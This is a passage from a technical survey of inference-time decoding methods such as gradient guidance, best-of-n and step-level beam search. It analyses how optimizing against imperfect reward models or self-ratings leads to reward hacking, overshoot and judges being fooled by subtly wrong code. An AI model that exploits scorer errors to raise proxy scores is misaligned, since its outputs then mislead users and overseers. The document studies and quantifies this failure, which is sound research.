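| Majority vote | 69.8% | 49.4% | 20.0% | 76.6% | 55.5% | 22.5% |
| Best-of-8 | 70.2% | 50.1% | 13.3% | 77.8% | 55.9% | 18.3% |
| ∇-Reasoner | 71.0% | 51.5% | 15.0% | 80.4% | 56.8% | 20.0% |
| GRPO | 70.8% | 52.8% | 16.7% | – | – | – |

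∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 in every column of the results table, but often narrowly. On MATH-500, where the results come from a single run, it led by four problems with the base model and 13 with the instruction-tuned one. A tree search called RAP reached 80.2% with the instruction-tuned model, solving one problem fewer than ∇-Reasoner. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, beat ∇-Reasoner on AIME 2025 with both models.

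Whether ∇-Reasoner uses less computation than the sampling methods depends on the measure. It makes up to 40% fewer calls to the model, but this count treats a call that processes a whole response and its gradient the same as one that produces a single token. In a simulated run on 83 AMC problems, ∇-Reasoner took 152 seconds, compared with 136 for best-of-8, and used 26 times as many arithmetic operations. Best-of-n could draw about 200 samples with that many operations, but the paper doesn't compare ∇-Reasoner with best-of-n at that size.

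The rejection rates give more direct evidence about the gradient. In best-of-8, the $k$-th sample has a $1/k$ chance of being the best so far, so on average 66% of samples fail to improve on the ones before. With ∇-Reasoner, only 29% to 40% of new continuations failed to raise the reward. Some of that difference may come from the starting point, because ∇-Reasoner changes one token of a response already kept in earlier comparisons, while best-of-n generates each sample from the prompt. Resampling the same token without the gradient steps would separate the two effects. The rates also measure improvement in the proxy score, not correctness.

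### The link to reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting gradient steps on an answer to training. Suppose a response is a point $x$ in a continuous space. Start it at a random draw from the reference model and let it move according to

$$dx_t = -\nabla L(x_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_t$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter. The theorem states that the distribution of $x_t$ approaches the one that minimizes

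$$-\mathbb{E}[\lambda\,r(x)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,p)$$

over all distributions $\rho$. This is the objective of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and its solution is the tilted distribution. Gradient steps pull points toward low loss while the noise spreads them out, and the two effects balance when the density is proportional to $\exp(-L(x))$, which equals $p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))$.

The noise is needed to sample from the tilted distribution. For example, if the reference distribution is a standard normal, the reward is $r(x) = x$, and $\lambda = 1$, the tilted distribution is a normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The noisy process reproduces this distribution, but without noise every point ends up at 1.

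The practical algorithm doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires added noise, but the algorithm's 20 gradient steps include none. The algorithm also uses approximate gradients, stops early, keeps a single token and then rejects some of the results. The theorem assumes without proof that the process converges, and it gives no convergence rate. It also extends the language model and the reward model to a continuous space where most points don't correspond to any text, and neither model has learned sensible values at those points.

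Even if the algorithm met the conditions, the theorem would guarantee only that it produces the same output distribution as ideal reinforcement learning on the same reward model, including the effects of that model's errors.

### Moving hidden states until the model approves

Other methods need no separate reward model. LatentSeek, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced, first has the model write an ordinary step-by-step answer. It then treats the hidden states behind roughly the first 20% of the tokens as adjustable. The same model rates the finished answer with a number $R$ between −1 and 0, and each hidden state $z_t$ moves by

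$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\,R\,\nabla_{z_t} \ln p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token it produced and $\eta$ is the step size. The model decodes new tokens from the changed states, continues the answer from there, and rates it again. The loop stops when the rating passes a threshold or after about ten rounds.

This formula uses the rating's value but not its gradient. Since $R$ is never positive, each update makes the current tokens less likely, which moves the model away from an answer it rated badly but not towards a better one in particular.

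Averaged over five models, LatentSeek gained between 4 and 16 percentage points over plain step-by-step answers, depending on the benchmark and the answer format. Format accounts for some of the largest gains. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 1.3 points when it had to put its answer in a box and by 18.7 points when it had to use JSON. The JSON requirement had reduced its unoptimized score from 88.9% to 66.4%. When Li and colleagues replaced the self-rating with a checker that had the correct answers, the average gain was 19 points. The search can therefore often reach hidden states that lead to correct answers, but the model's own rating frequently fails to identify them.

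The reasoning sometimes became unintelligible even when the final answer was right. Li and colleagues limit how many hidden states they change partly because incoherent text can make the self-rating unreliable.

*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) inserts an instruction to think step by step, then adjusts the instruction's hidden states at a middle layer of the network. Every later token can draw on those states through attention, so the gradient for each state reflects the whole response rather than a single token. The model scores only its final answer, giving 0 if it judges the answer correct and −1 if not. The updates stop when it judges an answer correct or after ten updates.

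Across five models, three benchmarks and two answer formats, GradCuit averaged 64.5%, compared with 62.1% for the strongest alternative. Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using the boxed format:

| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step answer | 60.5% |
| Inserted phrase, never updated | 62.0% |
| Random updates to its hidden states | 64.2% |
| Gradient updates (full method) | 66.6% |

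The inserted phrase and the random updates together account for 3.7 of the 6.1 points gained, and the gradient adds the other 2.4. On the three models used for a direct comparison, GradCuit with random updates scored slightly higher than LatentSeek with its gradient, 60.6% against 60.3%. This is less surprising given that the loop stops at a reward of 0, so every update follows a rejection. The gradient only makes the rejected response less likely, and a random update can have much the same effect.

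Even some of the last 2.4 points may come from longer steps rather than a better direction. Each random update had a total length equal to the learning rate, whereas Adam, the full method's optimizer, moves each coordinate by about that much. With tens of thousands of coordinates, the gradient steps were probably a hundred or more times longer. Random steps of the same length would be a fairer baseline.

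Both loops also have the same weakness as redrawing until an answer passes a probe, because each attempt is another chance to produce a wrong answer that the model tends to accept. GradCuit averaged only 2.4 attempts per problem, including the first, which limits this effect. Allowing more attempts on hard problems would increase it.

### Optimizing confidence directly

*Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) presents latent thought policy optimization, which uses the model's confidence as the reward $R$. The method adds up to ten placeholder tokens to the prompt and adjusts their embeddings over about 20 steps. At each step, it perturbs the embeddings with random noise $\epsilon$ and measures how concentrated the model's predictions are at the placeholder positions, using a measure like the one used to filter votes by confidence. It then moves the embeddings by an amount proportional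 to $R\,\epsilon$. The method is fast because the model writes only one answer, from the embeddings that gave the highest confidence. Llama-3.1-8B took 21 seconds per problem on average, compared with more than 500 seconds for LatentSeek.

The confidence score is always positive, so every update moves the embeddings toward the latest random perturbation, whether or not it was an improvement. A perturbation with a score of 6 moves them only 1.2 times as far as one with a score of 5. These differences would add up to a useful gradient over many steps, but 20 steps are few for tens of thousands of coordinates. Much of the optimization probably comes from keeping the most confident of the 20 attempts, as best-of-n would.

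The right baseline for these results is the same prompt with unadjusted placeholders. These scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, with the optimizer's settings either tuned to each benchmark or the same for all of them. ASDiv-Aug is a set of school word problems.

| Benchmark | No placeholders | Unadjusted placeholders | Optimized, tuned settings | Optimized, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.9% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
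| MATH-500 | 48.6% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 45.8% |
| ASDiv-Aug | 79.6% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 88.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

On all three larger benchmarks, optimizing confidence with fixed settings did worse than leaving the placeholders unchanged. It did better only on the two AIME contests, by one problem each. The evidence for larger gains comes from settings tuned to each benchmark.

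Ye and colleagues also describe a clear case in which the signal failed. When asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, the optimized model answered 120, with a confidence score of 6.375. An attempt that gave the correct answer, 2220, scored 4.781. The method chose the wrong answer because its objective favored the higher score.

They give a condition for when this happens. A small step up the confidence gradient raises the chance of a correct answer only if the step makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradient of correctness. If the search starts near a confident mistake, it can climb to that mistake and stay there. The condition can't be checked during decoding, because computing the gradient of correctness requires knowing which answers are correct.

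### How diffusion guidance overshoots

Gradient guidance is most common in diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until an image appears. Flow models transform noise in a similar way. Both produce continuous outputs rather than discrete tokens, so a decoder can add a reward gradient at every step. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that the usual way of adding this gradient pushes outputs too far toward high reward, even when the reward is correct.

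Let $X_t$ be the unfinished image at time $t$ and $X_1$ the finished one. Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution requires the gradient of $\ln h_t$, where

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\lambda\,r(X_1)) \mid X_t = x\right]$$

This averages over every image that could still result, like the correction factor for the next token. In practice, programs estimate the average from a few sampled completions, called particles, and often from just one.

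Dandapanthula and Boffi solve a simple case exactly. The reference distribution is a normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and the reward is $-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at a target $a$. The table, derived from their formulas, shows how far the mean moves, as a fraction of the distance to the target, and the remaining variance.

| Strength $\lambda\sigma^2$ | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one particle | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one particle |
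|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 42% | 67% | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

With one particle, the samples lose nearly all their variety and overshoot the point with the highest reward. The exact method pushes weakly toward higher reward while the outcome is still uncertain, but that uncertainty can't be estimated from a single particle, so the decoder pushes at full strength from the start. Adding particles helps slowly, because the outcome with $k$ particles differs from the outcome with one by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln k}$. Doubling that bound requires raising $k$ to the fourth power.

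A damping schedule corrects the error without extra particles. It replaces the constant strength with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\,s_t^2}$$

where $s_t^2$ is the variance of the finished sample given its current state. With $\lambda\sigma^2 = 1$, guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength at the end. This is exact only for a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. For real images, the user has to tune $\sigma$. Simply choosing a smaller constant $\lambda$ doesn't reproduce the tilted distribution.

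Gradient guidance also can't move samples between distant groups of outputs. Suppose half the samples fall in a good cluster and half in a bad one, and the reward is constant within each. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so guidance leaves the split at 50–50 however much the rewards differ. Drawing four samples and keeping the best raises the chance of a good one to 94%. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore use best-of-n to choose the cluster and damped guidance to improve samples within it.

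They tested damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. When the reward was brightness in one corner of the picture, ordinary guidance removed the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder and still brightened the corner. The evidence for damping on images is mainly examples like this. In the mathematical case, the error comes from the optimizer rather than the reward, so an operator who sets $\lambda$ carefully may still apply more pressure than intended.

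### Guidance in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model begins with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. Tejaswi and colleagues guide it by taking gradient steps on the logits of the masked positions before each round. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, compared this method with unguided generation, each time drawing four responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. They also had a separate judge model rate the results from 1 to 5, to detect overoptimization. These are the scores for Dream-7B:

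| Benchmark | Reward, unguided | Reward, guided | Judge, unguided | Judge, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 1.52 | 2.53 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| RM-Bench | 4.41 | 5.42 | 4.06 | 4.15 |
| Reward-Bench-2 | 2.60 | 3.39 | 4.18 | 4.23 |

Both scores rose, so guidance at this strength shows no sign of overoptimization. But the judge's ratings rose by less than a tenth of a point, and guidance took about 3.5 times as long. Unguided best-of-n could have drawn around 14 responses in that time instead of four.

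Guidance can also damage text in a way that the reward gradient doesn't measure. To save time, many decoders fill several masked positions at once, choosing each token independently of the others. Thaker and colleagues counted pairs in which one proposed token made the other much less likely. Guidance raised the average from 1.04 to 2.47 such pairs per prompt. In one geometry problem, a guided parallel decoder wrote 5² where the calculation needed 8², and the error carried into the final answer. FastGuide reuses the reward gradient for a group of tokens but updates the language model's predictions after each token. This kept most of the benefit of guidance and made it 2.8 to 4.4 times faster.

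### What small budgets leave untested

Best-of-8 has almost no chance of returning a response that the reference model produces once in a million draws. A gradient method doesn't have this limit, because it can raise the probability of a rare token directly. If the reward model scores some strange sequence far too high, enough gradient steps could construct that sequence even though no realistic number of samples would contain it.

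∇-Reasoner has several protections against this. The likelihood term penalizes improbable text, and the language model rewrites everything after the changed token. The optimizer settings also limit how far the logits move. Adam moves each logit by about the learning rate per step, so 20 steps at 0.01 or less shift it by roughly 0.2 at most. At the sampling temperature of 0.5, that changes the odds between two tokens by little more than a factor of two, so a token with a probability of one in a million stays extremely improbable.

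These protections weaken at stronger settings. With plain gradient descent, the logits of improbable tokens would barely move, because the gradient on each logit is proportional to the token's probability. Adam largely removes this limit by rescaling each logit's step separately. The final acceptance test doesn't protect against a flawed reward, since it uses the same reward model. A larger reward model raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is consistent with these runs doing little to exploit the smaller model's errors.

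Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps in every experiment. Yu and colleagues varied GradCuit's learning rate over a fourfold range, and accuracy stayed between 51.4% and 53.8%. To find a hacking threshold, an experimenter would have to increase the gradient steps well beyond these ranges while keeping the number of continuations fixed, and record the proxy score and the true reward at each setting.

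## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Experimenters increase the optimization strength of best-of-n, which has no gradient or step size, by drawing more samples. Several groups have drawn thousands per prompt, enough to see the true reward fall.

The decoder draws $n$ complete responses independently from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities, and it can generate all the samples in parallel. It uses $n$ times as much computation as generating a single response, plus the computation for scoring.

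### How far n samples move the output

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so we can replace each score with its percentile $u$, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, a single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of $n$ draws lands below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the reference model is then

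$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The average percentile of the returned response is $n/(n+1)$, which is also its chance of outscoring a fresh draw.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Going from 64 samples to 1,000 takes about 16 times the computation and adds only 2.7 nats of divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the lowest possible divergence for a given average percentile. With four samples, it reaches an average percentile of 80% at 0.64 nats, while the tilted distribution, which achieves the minimum, needs 0.62.

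Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. This holds even when every response has a different score. The derivation treats the percentile as continuous, but a real model can draw the same response twice. If a model has two equally likely responses, keeping the best sample can never move it more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from its original distribution, whereas the formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 samples. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With 64 samples and $\delta$ at one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied responses but can be far too high for one-word answers.

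### The winner's curse

In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated that value. Economists call this the winner's curse, and selection by any noisy score has the same problem. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

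Suppose that all of a model's responses are equally good and the scorer adds a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score overstates the response's quality by 0.85 on average with three samples, 1.77 with 16 and 3.24 with 1,000. This happens because choosing the highest score selects for large positive errors, even though the scorer is unbiased.

The chosen answers can still get better despite this disappointment. If the quality of the responses varies too, also with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. The best of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. Average quality rises with more samples, even though error makes up half of the winning score in both cases.

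Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the general version. If the proxy score and the true reward follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the average true reward of the returned response is $\rho$ times what a perfect scorer would achieve with the same samples. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 needs roughly 3,000 samples to match a perfect scorer with 16. Under this assumption, more samples still raise the average true reward whenever the correlation is positive. The true reward can fall only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

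### When the highest scores are wrong

Suppose that the true reward equals the proxy percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above that. The scorer ranks 95% of responses perfectly, but its favorite 5% are worthless. The average true reward is

$$\int_0^{0.95} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,(0.95)^{n+1}$$

| Samples (n) | Chance of a worthless response | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
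|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The hacking threshold is four samples, at a divergence of only 0.64 nats. By 16 samples, the decoder does worse than it would without selection.

A more accurate scorer raises the best number of samples, $n$, but only slowly. If a share $\varepsilon$ of responses is worthless but the scorer ranks them highest, the best $n$ is about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. It is 9 or 10 when 1% of responses are worthless in this way, and 31 when 0.1% are. Making this share 50 times smaller lets the decoder draw only about eight times as many samples before the answers get worse.

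### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem under the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking." It states that as the strength of best-of-n or a similar method increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. This leaves four cases:

- The true reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which is reward hacking.
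- It falls and then rises, which the paper calls reward grokking.
- It falls from the start.

The title promises more than the theorem, because the first case contains no hacking.

The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 30th and 50th percentiles of the proxy or between the 98th and 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is 0.21 with one sample, 0.07 with seven, 0.25 with 70 and almost 0 with 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with $n$. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy percentile rises, as in the 0.95 example.

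The error can mislead anyone tuning a decoder. In the counterexample, someone who raised $n$ until the true reward fell would stop at one sample and miss the higher peak near $n = 70$. HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing the strength, relies on there being a single peak. The paper also gives a rule that uses the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest percentiles to tell the four cases apart. In the 0.95 example those slopes are 1 and 0, so the rule predicts steady improvement, but the true reward collapses.

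In a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, a small Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The experimenters then made a proxy by corrupting the scores of the top 5% to 20% of responses, so that better summaries got lower scores. The true reward rose and then fell as $n$ increased. The fall follows from how they built the proxy, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real reward models have such errors.

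A second experiment used proxies whose errors were not planted. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold scores. The proxies were 44-million-parameter reward models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference labels from the gold model. In half of the training sets, the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

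In many of these runs, the true reward rose and then fell. In some it fell from the first extra sample, and in a few it dropped or stayed flat before rising at large $n$. Whether the true reward rose or fell therefore depended on the reward model, even with the same generating model and prompts. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data, but it also appeared with clean labels. The proxy reward models were about 30 times smaller than the generating model, which probably made hacking more common than it would be with reward models of similar size.

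### How reward error limits best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good best-of-n can be when all we know about the scorer is its average error. They compare it with a better policy, a distribution over responses with a high true reward, and define regret as that policy's average true reward minus best-of-n's.

The bound uses two quantities. The reward error $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the reference model's own responses. The coverage coefficient $C$ describes how rarely the reference model writes what the better policy would write. To compute it, take each response's probability under the better policy, divide by its probability under the reference model, and average over the better policy's responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once $n$ is sufficiently large compared with $C$,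 the regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any response up to $n$ times more likely, including those the scorer misjudges. An average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary responses can therefore become $n\varepsilon^2$ on the returned ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 at 100 samples and 1 at 10,000, which is the whole reward scale.

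Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For each $n$ above a small constant, there is a case with good coverage where best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For example, suppose one response in 2,500 is worthless but scores slightly above 0.5, while every other response has a score and a true reward of 0.5. The average squared error is 0.0001, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. With 2,500 samples, best-of-n returns a worthless response 63% of the time, and the average loss in true reward is 0.32. The theorem concerns the worst scorer for each $n$, so it doesn't imply that every imperfect scorer eventually makes answers worse.

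Tuning $n$ balances the two terms but doesn't remove the problem. In the worst case, the regret of best-of-n is on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best $n$, while a more cautious algorithm can achieve order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.046 against 0.01, ignoring constants and coverage. The disadvantage disappears if the better policy never increases a response's probability by more than a moderate factor relative to the reference model. Questions with right and wrong answers usually satisfy this condition. If 5% of the reference model's responses are right, a policy that returns only right answers makes each of them 20 times as likely.

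Their experiments used such questions. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated the answers, and four reward models scored them. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single sample when best-of-n used 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
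| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the OASST model rose and then fell as $n$ grew. The loss on MMLU could be noise, because those results have margins of error of about 6 points. The other three reward models still helped at 8,192 samples on all three benchmarks, though they may have helped more at a smaller $n$. A decoder can therefore choose among this many samples with a good scorer and keep at least some of the benefit. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three benchmarks.

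### Counting wins instead of rewards

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that Huang and colleagues measured the wrong things. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a reward has little meaning. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n returns. Sriraman and Block therefore measure performance by win rate, the chance that the returned response is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is essentially the share of pairs it ranks wrongly.

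With these measures, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} \ln(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) + \sum_y \max\left(\pi^*(y) - M p(y),\, 0\right), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the better policy and $p$ is the reference model. The sum is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference model's, which is roughly what best-of-n can't reproduce with $n$ samples. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only draws and scores samples can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is therefore nearly optimal for win rate, which may explain why it performs so well compared with more elaborate methods.

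The two results are compatible because a few responses with extreme rewards can change the average a lot while barely changing the win rate. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as one loss each, so an operator who worries about rare, harmful responses needs other measures too.

The change of measure doesn't prevent hacking either. In the 0.95 example, the true win rate rises from 50% with one sample to 66% with four, then falls to 43% with 16 and 6% with 64. The guarantee also quickly becomes uninformative for realistic scorers. If a reward model misranks one pair in ten, the first term exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall, with fewer than ten samples.

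Sriraman and Block propose a small change for operators who want to add samples safely. The decoder draws $n$ responses and returns a random one from the top $1/M$ of the ranking, with $M$ now fixed in advance. For any $n$, no response can then become much more than $M$ times as likely as before, so the guarantee no longer worsens with $n$. In the 0.95 example with $M = 4$, the average true reward approaches 0.68 as $n$ grows, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4.

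This variant prevents only the reward hacking that comes from increasing $n$, although the paper describes it as provably eliminating reward hacking. With $M = 20$ in the same example, the decoder would choose from the top 5% of responses and, given many samples, would almost always return a worthless one. $M$ now sets the optimization strength, and someone still has to choose it. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this and expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when $n$ doesn't need to grow freely.

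### Learned scorers and exact checks

For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly, for instance by running code on test cases. If the check measures exactly what the user wants, the proxy equals the true reward, so the average true reward of the best of $n$ answers can't fall as $n$ grows.

Reddy M and Karmakar compared an exact check with a learned scorer on small synthetic programs. Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden program made of four arithmetic operations, and a candidate's true reward was the share of eight test cases it matched when run. Choosing among candidates by running them raised the average true reward from 0.08 with one sample to 0.83 with 2,048. When the learned scorer chose instead, the average peaked near 512 samples and fell to 0.10 at 2,048.

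This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The improvement with execution was guaranteed, because the experiment defined the true reward as the result of execution. The learned scorer was a linear regression on a program's length and on how often each operation and each pair of neighboring operations appeared. Reddy M and Karmakar deliberately made it shallow to stand in for any scorer that judges surface features without running the program, so we can infer little from its collapse about a modern reward model.

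The paper's larger replication, which used a language with about ten billion possible programs, did not reproduce the collapse. The linear scorer leveled off, with a true reward of 0.191 at 256 samples and 0.184 at 4,096, a difference well within the noise. A stronger scorer built from decision trees kept improving, from 0.056 to 0.357 at 4,096 samples, but that was only 59% of what execution achieved with the same samples.

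Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of real Python code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the solutions, then Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored them without running them. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with two samples, choosing by Haiku's scores earned 84% of the reward earned by choosing with unit tests. With 32 samples, it earned only 73%. Sonnet's share fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be chance. A falling share means that the judge falls further behind unit tests as samples are added, even if the code it chooses doesn't get worse.

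The samples did include bad solutions that the weaker judge rated highly. On 13% of the problems where solutions differed in quality, at least one ordinary sample got a score of 0.8 or more from that judge while passing at most a fifth of the tests. The generating model hadn't been asked to fool the judge, so a few accidental mistakes that look convincing can be enough for best-of-n to hack it. When the experimenters did ask for subtly wrong code, most of the code was right, and the judge underrated it on average.

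Unit tests can miss errors too. When a check only passes or fails each answer, accuracy on a single prompt can level off far below 100% as the number of samples grows, but it can't rise and then fall, as it can with a graded score. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs are correct and pass the tests, 0.5% are wrong but also pass, and the rest fail. The decoder returns a random passing program, or a random failing one if none pass. Its accuracy is 1% with one sample, 52% with 100 and nearly 67% with 1,000, and it stays there. More samples make it more likely that some program passes but don't change the share of passing programs that are correct. Accuracy doesn't then fall, because the check can't score programs that exploit it above correct ones.

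## Searching over partial answers and revising in loops

Best-of-n works poorly when complete answers are rarely right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete answer is then right about once in 1,000 attempts, and eight attempts include a correct one only 0.8% of the time. With a scorer that recognized correct steps perfectly, the decoder could draw eight versions of each step and keep a correct one before moving to the next. It would write as much text as in eight complete attempts, but reach a correct answer 96% of the time. Real scorers make mistakes, though, and this search relies on the scorer at every step instead of once at the end.

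### Expanding, scoring and pruning

The standard method is step-level beam search. It works like beam search in translation, except that it adds a whole reasoning step at a time and ranks the results with a process reward model instead of by probability:

1. The model writes $K$ candidate first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them.
3. The decoder keeps the $b$ highest-scoring partial answers and discards the others.
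4. The model writes $K/b$ continuations of each survivor, which gives $K$ candidates again.

The decoder repeats steps 2 to 4 until all $b$ answers are complete.

This search can't recover a partial answer it has discarded, so an early scoring error does more harm here than in best-of-n. Suppose half of the model's attempts start with a method that always works and half with one that always fails. The scorer ranks finished answers correctly, but at the first step it scores the failing method higher. Best-of-8 returns a wrong answer only if all eight attempts start with the failing method, a 0.4% chance. A search that draws eight first steps and keeps one returns a wrong answer if any of the eight uses the failing method, a 99.6% chance. With two first steps, the chance is 75%, so drawing more candidates makes this search less accurate, even though it makes best-of-n more accurate.

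### Guided search against plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared step-level beam search with unguided sampling. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on training problems from GSM8K or MATH, then built two scorers from each model: a process reward model and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, for each number of finished solutions. The search drew eight candidates per surviving partial solution at every step, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as unguided sampling.

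On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points with a single finished solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The next table shows search's coverage minus plain sampling's coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems. In the last two rows, the training data contained no problems at the tested level.

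| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
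| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions generally grows with difficulty. It is 6 to 9 points larger on unfamiliar problems with the value model, but only 1 to 2 points larger with the process reward model, which was already performing poorly. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in the process reward model's training data contributed to its poor performance.

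Coverage is the chance that at least one solution is right, so it favors variety more than the accuracy of one chosen answer does. Suppose a search triples the chance that a solution is right, from 20% to 60%, but all 32 of its solutions share the same early steps and are right or wrong together. Its coverage is 60%, while 32 independent samples, each with a 20% chance of being right, have a coverage of 99.9%. The search would still be better for a user who wanted one answer and couldn't tell which sample was right. Coverage matters most when an exact check can find the correct solution afterwards, as in formal proofs.

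The search always kept one candidate in eight, so a larger $b$ does not mean harder optimization here either. Its coverage kept rising, but more slowly than plain sampling's. A second experiment, in which Yu and colleagues held $b$ at 8 and raised $K$ to make each round of pruning more selective, comes closer to overoptimization. Coverage did not improve and in some cases fell, even though the candidates kept from a larger pool score higher on average.

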